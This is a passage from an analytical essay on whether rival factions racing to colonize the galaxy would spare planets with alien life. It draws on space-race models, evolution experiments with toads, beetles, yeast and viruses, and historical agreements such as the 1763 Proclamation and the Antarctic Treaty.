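Below that limit, the richer of two groups in an open race gets everything, because it can send the same probes to the same places as the poorer one and use its extra resources to make them faster. A state that gives up resources for the sake of microbes makes itself the poorer group. But Sandberg shows that reaching top speed takes very little of the galaxy, so a state can give up some resources and still reach it.

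The energy needed for a launch grows roughly in proportion to gamma. A faction gathers that energy from a volume of space, which grows with the cube of its radius, so the radius it has to harvest grows only with the cube root of gamma. Armstrong and Sandberg's earlier work had shown that the solar system has enough energy for a launch at a gamma of 2. The highest speed that *Space races* considers is a gamma of 100 million, at which the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would start producing particles on contact with the probe. Even a launch at that speed would need a region only 464 times as wide as the solar system.

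On the pessimistic assumption that the launch at a gamma of 2 used up a whole solar system, a launch at a gamma of 100 would use up about 99, or one in a billion of those in the Milky Way. If one system in 1,000 has life, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the 99 does. A faction that finds life in one of them can skip it and use another slightly further out. Skipping even one system in ten would widen the region it needs by only 3.6 per cent.

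The systems at risk are the ones closest to home, because a group can win a race by gathering fuel there first. Sandberg imagines two groups competing for a destination 200 light-years away. One has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and gets there in 240 years, at 83 per cent of light speed. The other has the remaining 20 per cent, can reach only 55 per cent of light speed, and would take 361 years. But if the poorer group first spreads to nearby stars, gathers their resources, and uses them all on one dash, it can arrive in 214 years. It must gather for at least 7 years to win, but more than 40 would give its rival too much of a head start. By the paper's formula, the best time to stop is after roughly 12 years, when the group has collected about five solar systems' worth of mass.

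The example assumes that colonists can use a star's mass as soon as they reach it. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that it takes about 40 years to put a system's resources to use. That delay would ruin the plan over 200 light-years but would hardly matter over 2 million. The richer group could also copy the plan and reach the nearby stars first. Either way, a planet with microbes a few light-years from Earth would be in more danger than one on the far side of the galaxy.

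Sandberg concludes that powering a fast expansion still uses very little compared with what the expansion can reach. The mass of one solar system, nearly all of it in the star, would be enough to send about 540 billion tons of probes at 96 per cent of light speed to each of a million billion stars, roughly the number in a supercluster of galaxies.

### Lottery tickets and early wars

*Space races* makes an exception for factions that have reached the speed limit and are still competing. Whose probe arrives first then depends on luck, and each extra probe improves a faction's odds, so it can use any amount of material. The same is true if the route is so dangerous that almost every probe fails and the only remedy is to send enormous numbers. In both cases, a living planet is worth as much to a faction as the probes that could be made from it.

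The other exception is conflict, or anything else that gives factions a reason to use resources early. According to a calculation Sandberg cites, factions could eventually achieve 10³⁰ times as much with the same resources by waiting, because computing takes less energy as the universe cools. A faction that believed this and felt safe would leave most of its matter alone for an extremely long time. This would spare microbes on its planets, perhaps for longer than their star lasts. If the faction felt threatened, it might turn the same planets into weapons within a century.

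### A contest for one galaxy

In 2026 Wei Dai and several others argued in the comments under one of Dai's posts about whether racing uses up most of what is claimed. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that a faction could win a larger share by burning more resources. Greenblatt thought a tiny fraction of a faction's resources would be enough to launch an absurd number of probes at nearly top speed, but warned that this might be totally wrong. Another commenter added that most matter lies between home and the farthest reachable galaxies. The commenter argued that by the time colonists there have slowed down and started to harvest it, the frontier will be far ahead, so they'll struggle to use what they harvest to speed it up.

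Dai accepted that extra speed might stop helping but thought extra ships, including warships and escorts, would keep helping. Colonies in the middle might also have plenty to fight over. If no craft can fly more than about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, every colony has new targets at the edge of its range. If colonists can also turn a star into energy quickly, for example by feeding it to small black holes, they can use the whole star to try to reach those targets first.

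Dai illustrated this with a small contest. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, and each galaxy is worth 1. If one player spends a and the other spends b, the first ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

The first part is what the player has left, and the second is the share of the new galaxy it wins. Spending slightly more lowers the first part by 1 per unit and raises the second by b/(a + b)² per unit, so the player should stop when b/(a + b)² = 1. The players are in the same position, so both spend the same amount c. Then c/(2c)² = 1, which gives c = 0.25. Each spends half of what it owned, gets half the new galaxy, and finishes with 0.75. If they had agreed to spend almost nothing, they would still have split the galaxy equally and finished with about 1 each.

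That is a lot of waste, but it need not harm any microbes. Each player still has 0.25 of a galaxy that it doesn't want to spend. If the state's systems with life make up 0.1 of a galaxy, it can keep them in the part it doesn't spend and lose nothing in the race.

If the prize is large enough, the players spend everything they own. For a prize worth V, the same steps give c = V/4, which reaches each player's full 0.5 when V is 2. With a prize of 10, both would like to spend 2.5 but have only 0.5. A state that keeps 0.1 untouched then spends 0.4 against the company's 0.5, and wins 44 per cent of the prize (0.4/0.9) instead of 50. If it held back a fifth of its resources in ten such contests in a row, with the winnings from each used in the next, its share would fall to about 10 per cent.

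A prize of 10 is modest for the start of a race, when factions that own parts of one solar system are competing for billions of others. As they fill the galaxy, the prize shrinks relative to what they own. So the contest puts the most pressure on factions early on, when leaving anything alone would set them back the most.

All this assumes that shares are proportional to spending, as in a lottery. If shares instead depend on spending raised to a power r, so that the first player wins aʳ/(aʳ + bʳ), each player spends rV/4. When r is 0.1, a player who doubles its spending improves its odds by only 7 per cent. Even for a prize of 10, each player spends just 0.25, and the state can spare its living systems without losing any of its share. For a much larger prize, both would still spend everything, but a state that held back 0.1 would win 49.4 per cent instead of 50.

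Much of the disagreement between Dai and Greenblatt is about r. In Sandberg's open race below the speed limit, r is effectively infinite because the faster side takes everything, so the state could lose the whole galaxy because of its missing fifth. At the speed limit, more energy makes no difference, so r for energy is close to zero. For the number of probes, r could be about 1 until there are so many that one is almost certain to arrive at the earliest possible moment. Nobody knows what r would be for battles over newly settled systems.

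Greenblatt also thought that factions would probably negotiate their way out, since few are likely to want expansion for its own sake. Dai replied that, as in the button game, even an easy negotiation favours whoever can credibly threaten to burn everything. Dai added that some resources might be worth more per unit in bulk. The amount of waste heat a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass, so a player with twice the mass might get four times the use. If so, each living planet would be worth more to a faction that already had a lot, and factions would become more reluctant to leave one alone as they grew richer.

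### How much of a star can a race use?

Ord said in the same exchange that he used to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of a galaxy's resources. After spending some time on the question, he had lowered his credence to something like 30 per cent. His reasons included the falling returns to speed, the shielding that fast probes need, and the difficulty of using up a star quickly. He also expected only a small number of hops, which would leave little time for locusts to evolve.

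Ord also pointed out that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction is lost. They are consistent with a loss of less than a millionth, if "burning" a star means using the light it gives off during the race. The toy colony from earlier takes 240,000 years to cross the Milky Way. In that time the Sun gives off energy equal to about one part in 60 million of its mass, so colonists could capture all of that light and leave nearly all the energy in the Sun's mass unused.

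A race that an economist might reasonably describe as wasting nothing could still be disastrous for life on planets. A swarm of collectors that blocked the Sun for even a few years would kill most life on Earth's surface. Ord's 30 per cent is a credence about waste, so the chance that a race would harm alien life could be much higher. But Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a faction could spare the life there by leaving a gap in the swarm, and lose almost no energy.

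Sparing the planet itself could delay the colonists a little or a lot, depending on what their probes use as fuel. The Sun weighs as much as 333,000 Earths, so if colonists can turn a star into energy, leaving one Earth alone means giving up three millionths of the system's mass. On the earlier assumptions, a probe that would otherwise fly at 99.5 per cent of light speed would arrive about one day late after crossing the galaxy. But if they can't use the star's mass or its light and depend on rocky planets, Earth is half of what they have, and sparing it would make the same probe about 1,200 years late.

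At least one way of expanding might use up nearly everything claimed. One blogger proposed probes that copy themselves in flight. These would have to throw matter backwards to bring whatever they picked up to their own speed. The faster they went, the more they would have to throw, and whatever they threw would be hard for anyone following to use. The blogger thinks competing probes could turn much of the reachable universe into rocket exhaust. A commenter objected that going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes an extraordinary amount of energy for very little extra distance, and that a probe flying straight at 99 per cent would beat a faster one that kept swerving towards fuel. The blogger agreed that swerving matters but thought probes taking similar routes would still compete to be fastest.

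Ord thinks that rivals might also waste most of the available resources by sending more and more craft to fight over each newly settled system. He says we are quite ignorant on the topic and doesn't think there are strong arguments either way yet.

### Holding on to a claim

Most of this assumes that the race for a system ends when somebody claims it. *Space races* bases this assumption on a scorched-earth threat, in which a defender would burn everything rather than surrender it.

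The threat works only if the invader believes it. Suppose an invasion uses up resources worth 10 and the system is worth 100. The invader will attack unless it thinks the defender is at least 90 per cent likely to carry out the threat. A defender who would rather surrender and live is unlikely to convince the invader of that, though it could give the decision to an AI with orders to carry out the threat.

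Scorched earth is one reason to expect defence dominance, which one commenter in a related discussion thought was about 80 per cent likely. The commenter reckoned that letting locusts expand freely would therefore lose only about 20 per cent of the value of the future, since under defence dominance everyone else could keep what they had claimed. Both figures are personal guesses. They also leave out some unlikely disasters, such as someone deliberately triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A tiny faction might be able to trigger it, and holding a system wouldn't protect against it.

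If defence has the advantage over attack, a faction that holds an inhabited system can leave the life there alone for as long as it wants, though a company's mines would be just as secure. If attack has the advantage, factions can never stop arming, and a planet that survived the first wave of colonists could be used to make armour for a later one.

The threat is also weaker when the state is guarding a living planet, because it wouldn't burn the planet itself. If the system's rock is worth 100 and the planet holds half of it, the company could expect to get 50 even if the state carried out its threat in full, so an invasion costing 10 would still be worth it.

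## What expanding populations on Earth show

Hanson's argument depends on selection working quickly at a frontier, and an agreement would depend on someone being able to hold settlers back. Biologists have measured animals, plants and microbes as they spread into empty territory, and governments have tried to keep people from settling land they wanted. None of these cases involves alien life, so any conclusion about planets with life is an inference.

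### Toads, beetles and cress

In 1935 Queensland's sugar industry released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging its crops. The toads are poisonous to most animals that try to eat them, and within 70 years they had overrun more than a million square kilometres of Australia. Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006) reported in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* that the invasion front was advancing about five times as fast as it had at first. Ahlstrom's *Toxic toads spread faster in Australia*, a newspaper account that quotes the researchers at length, gives the front's speed as about 10 kilometres a year from the 1940s to the 1960s and more than 50 by the time of the study.

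The researchers waited for the toads at a site 60 kilometres east of Darwin and measured the legs of every toad they met over ten months. Toads with long legs for their size arrived first and travelled farther over three days. In Queensland, legs were longest in newly arrived populations and got shorter over the following 60 years.

Biologists call this spatial sorting. The fastest toads of each generation end up together at the edge, where they can mate only with one another, so their offspring tend to inherit speed from both parents. Toads at the edge also have plenty of food because few others have arrived. Hanson's frontier colonists pull ahead in much the same way.

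The leg measurements are weaker evidence than the headline suggests. *Welcome, toad overlords*, a 2006 blog post, reproduces the study's figures. Leg length accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in how far toads travelled and 11 per cent of the variation in when they arrived, and a population's age accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in leg length. Some readers thought these effects were too small to support the headline. Others replied that field data are always noisy and that selection can work on small differences.

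Hudson, Brown and Shine (2016), in *It is lonely at the front*, later measured more than 3,000 toads from 67 sites in Hawaii and Australia. They found that legs first got shorter as the toads spread and lengthened again only near the front, and that the males with the longest legs lived in the oldest populations. The evidence about speed is better. Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016) report in *Constructing an Invasion Machine* that toads from the front travel much faster and farther than toads from long-settled areas, and pass this ability on to their offspring. So the toads probably evolved to spread faster, even if their legs explain only part of it.

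The toads were also crossing different country, so it is harder to know how much of the fivefold increase came from evolution. Ochocki and Miller (2017) avoided this problem in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* by studying bean beetles in a laboratory. They joined Petri dishes into a long row, put seven black-eyed peas in each, and released 50 beetles at one end. In every 30-day generation, the beetles had two hours to crawl along the row before they bred. In nine of the rows, the researchers left the beetles where they had crawled. In nine others, they mixed all the beetles together after each crawl and put them back at random, with the same number in each dish as before, so the fastest beetles had no better chance than any others of breeding at the edge.

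After ten generations, the beetles left where they had crawled had spread 8.9 per cent farther on average than the others. In the toy version of Hanson's model, ten generations cover 500 light-years, so the same advantage would put one faction about 44 light-years ahead, or nearly a full hop.

Williams, Kendall and Levine ran a similar experiment with thale cress, a small weed (*Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, 2016). They sowed 14 genetic lines in equal numbers at one end of a row of pots and let the plants spread for six generations. In some rows they replaced each new generation with plants drawn at random from the original seed mix, so that no line could get ahead.

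When the pots stood side by side, the plants that could evolve spread 11 per cent farther than those that couldn't, which might have been chance. When the gaps between pots were 12 times the average distance a seed travels, the evolving plants spread three times as far as the others. The evolving plants hardly slowed down as the gaps widened from 4 to 12 times that distance, but the others did. The successful lines tended to be taller, compete better in crowded pots and have seeds that travelled farther. Stars are also separated by long gaps, so this may be the closest match to a race in space. But Williams and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gaps themselves selected for plants that spread well.

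### What sorting needs

Unlike toads, a faction's probes could have enough error correction to prevent almost all mutations, but an expanding population can change without new mutations. Cress mostly pollinates itself, so the 14 lines were practically clones, and the results came from some lines outrunning others. Ochocki and Miller also think that their beetles evolved by sorting the variation they started with. If the state and the company both launch probes that copy themselves perfectly, one kind of probe could still outrun the other, as some lines of cress did.

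The number of generations matters more. Six were enough for the cress and ten for the beetles, while the toy colony would need about 2,000 to cross the Milky Way. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that two or three hops could reach everything, these experiments give little reason to expect much sorting after launch.

Selection also favoured some traits and not others. In *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017) found that flour beetles at the edge evolved to travel farther but multiplied more slowly. A race to colonize space could likewise favour better engines without favouring cruelty.

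Luck can also decide who holds the frontier. One or two beetles often founded the colony in the farthest dish, and their genes, good or bad, passed to everyone who came after them. Speeds varied 41 times as much among the rows where sorting could happen as among the mixed ones, and the two slowest rows were among the former. A careful faction might therefore end up in front by accident. But in the cress experiment, the evolving plants spread more predictably than the others. Ochocki and Miller suggest that the results differ because sexual reproduction keeps reshuffling the beetles' genes, while among clones the fastest line takes over. Probes would be more like the cress, so luck would probably help restraint less than the beetle experiment suggests.

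### Yeast that shares its food

Experiments with microbes give some reason to think that expansion can favour cooperation. In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation* (2013), Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues used yeast that could not take in table sugar directly. Some cells, called cooperators, released an enzyme that broke the sugar down outside the cell, where any neighbour could eat it. Others, called defectors, made no enzyme and ate the sugar that cooperators had broken down. The researchers added a drug that slowed only the cooperators, which let them control how large a growth disadvantage cooperators had.

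In a shaken flask, the cooperators' share of the population fell whatever their starting numbers, although a flask of only cooperators grew faster than a flask of only defectors. When the researchers put a drop of the mixture on a plate and let it spread, the cooperators' share fell at first and then rose as the colony grew.

Only a few cells found each new stretch of the edge, so by chance some stretches soon contained only cooperators and others only defectors. The cooperators' stretches no longer fed defectors, so they grew faster and spread sideways into their neighbours' path. When the researchers supplied a sugar that needed no breaking down, the cooperators stopped gaining. They also gained nothing in a simulated colony that could spread only along a line, where they had no neighbours to overtake.

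Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013), in *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, also found that cooperating yeast became more common at the front and could outrun a wave of defectors behind them.

The calculation by Van Dyken and colleagues shows why outrunning is possible. Let a cell's normal growth be 1, let b be what it gains from cooperating neighbours, and let c be what it pays to cooperate. A front made up of cooperators grows at 1 + b − c. The defectors behind it are on ground that cooperators already occupy, so they advance only as fast as their advantage of c allows. The cooperators stay ahead if

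1 + b − c > c, or c < (1 + b)/2.

If neighbours give no benefit (b = 0), a lineage at the front can give up as much as half of its growth without being overtaken. Van Dyken and colleagues note that b can also be negative. If cells at the front cut each other's growth by a fifth, their lineage would still stay ahead as long as it gave up less than 40% of its growth (c < 0.4). Getting to the front first therefore matters a great deal, whether the lineage there helps or harms its neighbours.

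If this carried over to space, a careful state that reached the frontier first could show considerable restraint without losing its lead. But yeast cells can't jump over their neighbours, whereas the company's probes could fly past the state's colonies to the next empty star. Van Dyken and colleagues say that their result would not hold for species that spread over very long distances, and that the advantage lasts only as long as the expansion does.

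The cooperators also helped only other yeast, and they did it by eating the sugar faster. The nearest equivalent in space is a faction whose colonies share designs and spare parts. It would probably expand faster than a faction whose colonies hoard them, but it could use that advantage to strip living planets sooner.

Even the result about cooperation doesn't hold for every microbe. In *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Luo, Lu and colleagues studied a bacterium that moves across surfaces in swarms. Cheats invaded the population when it spread repeatedly over a solid surface, but not when it was kept in well-mixed liquid. This is the opposite of what happened with the yeast, so it would be unwise to use either result to predict how factions would behave.

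### Viruses that spare their hosts

An experiment with viruses bears more directly on restraint, because it tested how hard one kind of life exploits another. Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, moved a virus and the bacteria it infects among many small populations. Letting the virus move between any two populations favoured "rapacious" strains, which entered and left their hosts quickly and soon killed them off but produced fewer viruses overall, while "prudent" strains did better when the virus could move only locally. Mutations in a single gene were enough to make a virus rapacious.

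*The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of work on how harmful parasites become, calls the mechanism "self-shading". A parasite that kills quickly uses up the hosts around it. If it can't travel far, it runs out of hosts, while milder strains still have healthy ones nearby. A parasite that can travel anywhere avoids this shortage by moving on to new hosts.

Local movement isn't always enough to produce restraint. In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr used three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*: one that made a poison, one that was sensitive to it, and one that resisted it. The sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, the resistant strain outgrew the poisoner, and the poisoner killed the sensitive strain. Growing too fast was bad for a patch of resistant bacteria in the long run, because it drove out the local poisoners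 and let the sensitive strain move in and replace the patch.

The resistant strain evolved the weakest competitive ability when all three strains were present and bacteria could migrate only to neighbouring wells. The researchers take this as a sign of restrained growth. The strain became more competitive when it lived alone or when bacteria could migrate anywhere. Restraint required both a local population and some consequence for unrestrained growth.

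A race to colonize space would probably provide neither condition for restraint. Prudent viruses do well because they need living hosts later, but a company that wants iron will never need the microbes. And as long as unsettled systems remain, a colony that ruins its own system can send its descendants to a new one. The few long hops that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would be an extreme case of unrestricted migration, which makes damage easiest to leave behind.

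Laboratory experiments with one virus and one host may also exaggerate the speed of evolution. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities* followed a virus living among many other microbes in containers of compost. In closed containers, the virus caused enormous outbreaks for 40 weeks without any detectable evolution. When the researchers moved material between containers, new variants appeared, spread, and replaced the old ones. Isolation can keep a population unchanged for a long time, which would be good in colonies founded by people who cared about microbes.

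### A line along the mountains

Selection would matter much less if some authority could hold the careless factions back. Britain tried to do this in North America, where it had just won a huge territory from France and a war with several Native nations had broken out. In October 1763, George III's Royal Proclamation reserved the land west of the Appalachian watershed for those nations. It barred colonial governors from granting the land and private buyers from purchasing it, and it ordered settlers already there to leave. Only the Crown could buy land, at a public meeting with the nation that held it. The government mainly wanted to avoid paying for more frontier wars.

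British soldiers tried to enforce the line. In the mid-1760s, troops from Fort Pitt, where Pittsburgh now stands, drove out families who had settled illegally nearby and burned their cabins. Many of the families came back after the soldiers left. In 1768 Pennsylvania made it punishable by death to stay on land that the Native nations had not sold. It sent messengers to read the law to the settlers, but most stayed anyway.

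Rich colonists evaded the rule more quietly. In a private letter in 1767, George Washington told the surveyor William Crawford that the ban was only a temporary measure to calm the Native nations. He asked Crawford to look for good land beyond the line without drawing attention. Virginia and Pennsylvania both claimed the country around Fort Pitt, so each had a reason to want its own people there first.

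The Crown then gave way. In 1768 it bought a vast area south of the Ohio River from the Haudenosaunee (Six Nations), although the Shawnee and others hunted there and had not agreed to sell. In 1772 the army abandoned Fort Pitt to save money. By the time of the American Revolution, tens of thousands of settlers were living beyond the mountains.

The ban did have some effect on speculators, who resented the Proclamation partly because it denied them the legal title they needed to resell land. A family that only wanted to farm could do without title. Similarly, a rule against mining living planets might stop a company that still needed investors and customers on Earth. It would do much less to restrain a probe that had already left and could build everything it needed.

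Britain could not keep settlers behind its line even though its soldiers were a few days' march away and a letter could reach London in a month or two. A government on Earth would have even less hope of stopping colonists who were already 50 light-years away, because a question and its answer would take at least a century.

But the settlers were also harder to control than probes would be. Thousands of families each decided for themselves whether to cross the mountains, while only a few factions may ever be able to launch probes. A probe run by intent-aligned AI also wouldn't cross a line that its owner wanted it to respect. The Proclamation is therefore a poor guide to whether the state could restrain its own probes, though a better one to whether it could restrain the company.

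The Native nations could also fight, and Britain drew the line largely because they did. Even so, it moved the line after only five years. Microbes could not fight, so nobody would have that reason for restraint toward them.

### Antarctica before the miners

The Antarctic Treaty has lasted much longer. Twelve countries signed it in 1959, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The treaty left these claims as they were. Nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim, so rushing to build a base brings no legal advantage. The treaty also bans military activity and nuclear explosions, and lets the main parties inspect one another's stations at any time.

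The Antarctic Treaty said nothing about mining. In 1988 the treaty countries finished negotiating a convention that would have allowed mining under strict rules, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 the treaty countries signed an environmental protocol in Madrid that bans all mining except for scientific research. From 2048 any country with a vote can ask for a review of how the protocol is working, but the countries can't lift the ban unless binding rules on mining are in force.

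The protocol protects native life directly and requires visitors to take precautions against bringing in foreign microbes. Its weakness is that each country makes the final decision about its own projects. When Russia planned to drill into Lake Vostok, which lies under nearly four kilometres of ice and might contain its own microbes, other countries worried that the kerosene in the borehole would contaminate the water. They could comment on the plan but not veto it, and Russian drillers reached the lake in 2012. Under a similar agreement in space, the state could complain about the company's survey of a frozen ocean, but the company could still go ahead.

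The ban on mining also cost its signatories almost nothing at the time. Ice covers nearly all of Antarctica, and no company was ready to mine there. People in the same region showed far less restraint when they could profit immediately. Sealers found large colonies of fur seals on the South Shetland Islands in 1819 and almost wiped them out within a few years. After the Second World War, whaling countries agreed on catch limits for the Southern Ocean that were far too high, and Soviet fleets secretly killed many more whales than they reported. Blue whales there came close to extinction.

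A faction that could get all the iron it wanted from asteroids would have little reason to exploit a living planet, much as countries had little reason to mine Antarctica. A faction that needed the planet to launch its next probes would have a stronger incentive, like the sealers who hunted in the South Shetlands. The timing of an agreement matters too, since the Antarctic Treaty countries banned mining before any of them had mines there to give up.

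Space colonies also differ from Antarctic mines because they can multiply. A secret mine in Antarctica would have made its owner richer, but it wouldn't have multiplied, and other countries would have had years to find it and respond. A colony on a forbidden planet could launch a thousand probes before anyone else knew about it. A faction that kept its promise while another cheated might therefore lose most of the stars it could have reached, whereas a country in the same position in Antarctica would have lost some minerals.

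## Agreeing on rules before anyone leaves

The Antarctic Treaty countries banned mining before any of them had a mine there to give up, and factions that want to protect living planets may have a similar chance before anyone launches a probe. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson calls this period the "crucial era". It begins when competing groups first become able to colonize other stars, and ends once enough colonists with different aims are so far away, and moving so fast, that threats and rewards from home no longer affect them.

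While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, anyone who leaves without permission can expect richer and better-equipped pursuers. Suppose the company secretly sends a probe to a star 50 light-years away at half the speed of light, a 100-year trip. If engineers at home later build craft that fly at 80 per cent of light speed, the state can make the trip in 62.5 years, so it could launch 37 years after the company and still arrive first. If the best speed has risen only to 51 per cent, the state must launch within two years. Once speeds stop improving, a faction that starts late can't catch up.

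Pursuers' weapons also become useless as the gap widens, because distant targets have time to change course unpredictably. A group with a big enough head start might even escape for good. *Space races* points out that, in an expanding universe, a group can settle places its rivals can never reach, sometimes even if it travels more slowly than they do. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) thought that weaker groups in deep space would most likely respond to powerful groups' attempts to constrain them by fleeing at a large fraction of light speed or by expanding in every direction to claim as much as possible. Expanding would be much worse for alien life.

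Sandberg doesn't expect settlement to waste much, but still thinks groups have to agree on ground rules before they leave. Groups lose the ability to enforce agreements over large distances, so the results could be very bad if they lose contact while they have bad rules or none. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, Torres, a philosopher who opposes space colonization, compares the problem to a robbery where the police take so long to arrive, three weeks, that you might as well not have any.

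These writers worry mostly about conflict and wasted resources. But a rule about living planets would also have to be agreed before anyone leaves, since a faction that can't stop distant colonists from burning stars can't stop them from mining an ocean either.

### Three ways to choose the future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks when people get to decide where the world is heading. Assadi calls the alternative an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming spread this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

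Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent groups, or a defensive advantage so strong that a group can ignore its competitors without losing what it has. It is hard to see what else would prevent one, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of having no world government, a 50 per cent chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50 per cent chance that defence is also too weak. The chance that all three are missing is then 15 per cent. These numbers are made up, and Assadi doesn't defend any particular ones, but they illustrate that someone would have to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold to dismiss the danger.

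Assadi doesn't discuss alien life. Each condition would let people spare it if they wanted to, but wouldn't make them want to.

A world government could ban landings on living planets and inspect every probe before launch. It could also order its probes to strip every planet, and no other faction could protect them. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even one lasting a million years would cover a tiny part of the time Earth has left. But a million years might be long enough to decide what happens to alien life in our own galaxy. The toy colony crosses the Milky Way in only 240,000 years, so a government that enforced its rules for that long could decide how its people settled all of it.

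People can coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved along one spot every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones, and the fishers policed the system themselves. The state and the company could similarly divide up the nearby stars and agree that neither gets the living planets. But unlike the fishers, who could see each other every morning, factions would have to trust colonists they couldn't watch.

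Assadi describes two obstacles to such trust, even among perfectly rational groups. They may know things they can't safely reveal, such as how strong they are, and they may be unable to guarantee that they will keep a promise later. One proposed remedy, from research on environmental treaties, is for every signatory to deposit a large sum that it loses if it cheats. That might work when the prize is small, but it is hard to imagine a deposit large enough to deter a company that could gain half the galaxy by cheating.

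Another idea is for rivals to jointly build machines that enforce their agreement, but one side could rig them. A 2015 programming contest asked for software that would seem to check nuclear warheads properly while secretly helping one side cheat. The winning program could count an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead. The company's engineers could similarly rig a life detector they built with the state, so that it found no life on any planet the company wanted to mine.

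If defence is easier than attack, factions don't need to trust each other to protect their own planets. For thousands of years, farmers had no ships that could reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, and the islanders went on hunting and gathering. A careful faction that held its systems as securely could keep its living planets safe forever. But farmers still cleared forests elsewhere, and strong defences around the state's systems would not protect microbes in the company's.

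Strong defence even makes the other two conditions harder to bring about after launch. If a system takes far fewer resources to hold than to capture, a government or an alliance can't do much about a colony that is already breaking the rules. Settling the rules before launch therefore matters most when defence is strong.

### Who gains by leaving early

Humanity as a whole would lose almost nothing by waiting, since even a million-year delay would put only about 0.02 per cent of the reachable universe out of reach.

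A single faction faces a very different calculation. If the company goes early while the state waits, it could take nearly everything, but if it waits while the state goes early, it could be left with almost nothing. So unless it can trust the state, the company does better by going early whatever the state does, and the state can reason the same way.

Whether the state and the company would both prefer a deal depends on how much a race wastes. In Wei Dai's contest for a galaxy, each player finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy if they race and about 1 if they agree not to, so both would sign an agreement they could trust. But if Greenblatt is right that burning more resources hardly improves a faction's share, the state loses little by showing restraint. A race would also leave each player with nearly 1, so a company that doesn't care about microbes would have little reason to sign anything.

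The state could still get such an agreement by offering star systems in exchange. Suppose each side would otherwise get 50 billion systems, and one system in 1,000 has life, so the company would hold 50 million living systems. If the state offered it two lifeless systems for each living one that it left alone, the company would come out ahead, and the state would give up 100 million systems, or 0.2 per cent of its total. That is a very good deal for someone who cares about living planets. It would also be an ordinary trade, since the company wouldn't yet control any living planet that it could threaten to harm.

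Improving technology is another reason to wait. According to the formula from *Space races* used earlier for inspections, a faster probe can make up for a late start, and the farther it has to go, the less extra speed it needs. If the company expects its engines to improve from 80 to 90 per cent of light speed over the next 20 years, it should wait to launch toward anything more than about 144 light-years away but launch now toward anything closer, so the nearest living planets are most at risk from a rush to launch.

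This assumes nobody else acts in the meantime. If rational factions all waited until technology stopped improving, the richest would then beat the others to every star. Sandberg notes that this gives a weaker faction a reason to launch early and in secret.

A fast launch would be hard to hide. The two-ton fusion rocket from the earlier discussion of braking, which carries a 30-gram payload at 87 per cent of light speed, would take more than a quarter of the energy the world now uses in a year, even with no losses. At 10 per cent of light speed, by the same formulas, the rocket would weigh about 70 grams, and a large power station could supply the energy in about nine hours, or perhaps a few days if the launcher were wasteful. A company with the rest of this very advanced technology could probably hide such a launch.

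The slow probe would take 500 years to travel 50 light-years. If the state found out within the first 400 years, it could send a probe at 87 per cent of light speed and arrive first. So a secret launch works only if it stays secret for centuries and everyone else stays at home. A short pause would be fairly safe from this kind of cheating, but a long one would reward it.

The philosopher William MacAskill, writing about AI for the research organization Forethought in *How to Make the Future Better*, gives some reason to think rivals can stick to a slower pace. The United States could pledge to limit how many new power stations it builds each year and keep to it, and China could then do the same. Each could probably detect cheating and respond the following year, which makes cooperation much easier than if they faced the choice only once.

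A probe launch is closer to a one-time decision, because nobody can call the probe back. Factions would therefore do better to limit the infrastructure built before a launch, such as solar collectors, giant lasers and self-copying factories. These take years to build, which gives rivals a chance to notice and respond.

### If one faction wins before the race starts

A race between the stars needs at least two factions that are still able to run it. One writer on space governance describes three stages at which a single group could take control of the long-term future:

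1. On Earth, probably through very capable AI or self-copying machines.
2. In the solar system, by capturing the Sun's energy with a swarm of collectors.
3. In the galaxy, by settling the stars first.

The writer guesses that about 70 per cent of the outcome depends on the first stage, 30 per cent on the second, and almost nothing on the third. A faction that controls the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving, or use its lasers to push its own probes and disrupt those of its rivals.

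The second stage could be over quickly because the swarm's own power speeds up its construction. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart, 99 per cent of the material arrives in the last 4 of 31 years. By the writer's estimate, a rival that started four years late would need to invest about 80 times as much to catch up. One commenter replies that any faction with this technology would see the danger and start growing at once, so perhaps nobody would get a four-year lead. Another thinks today's space industry is so far from this capability that a project big enough to close the gap couldn't stay secret. The writer admits that the estimate of how long a swarm would take to build is subjective.

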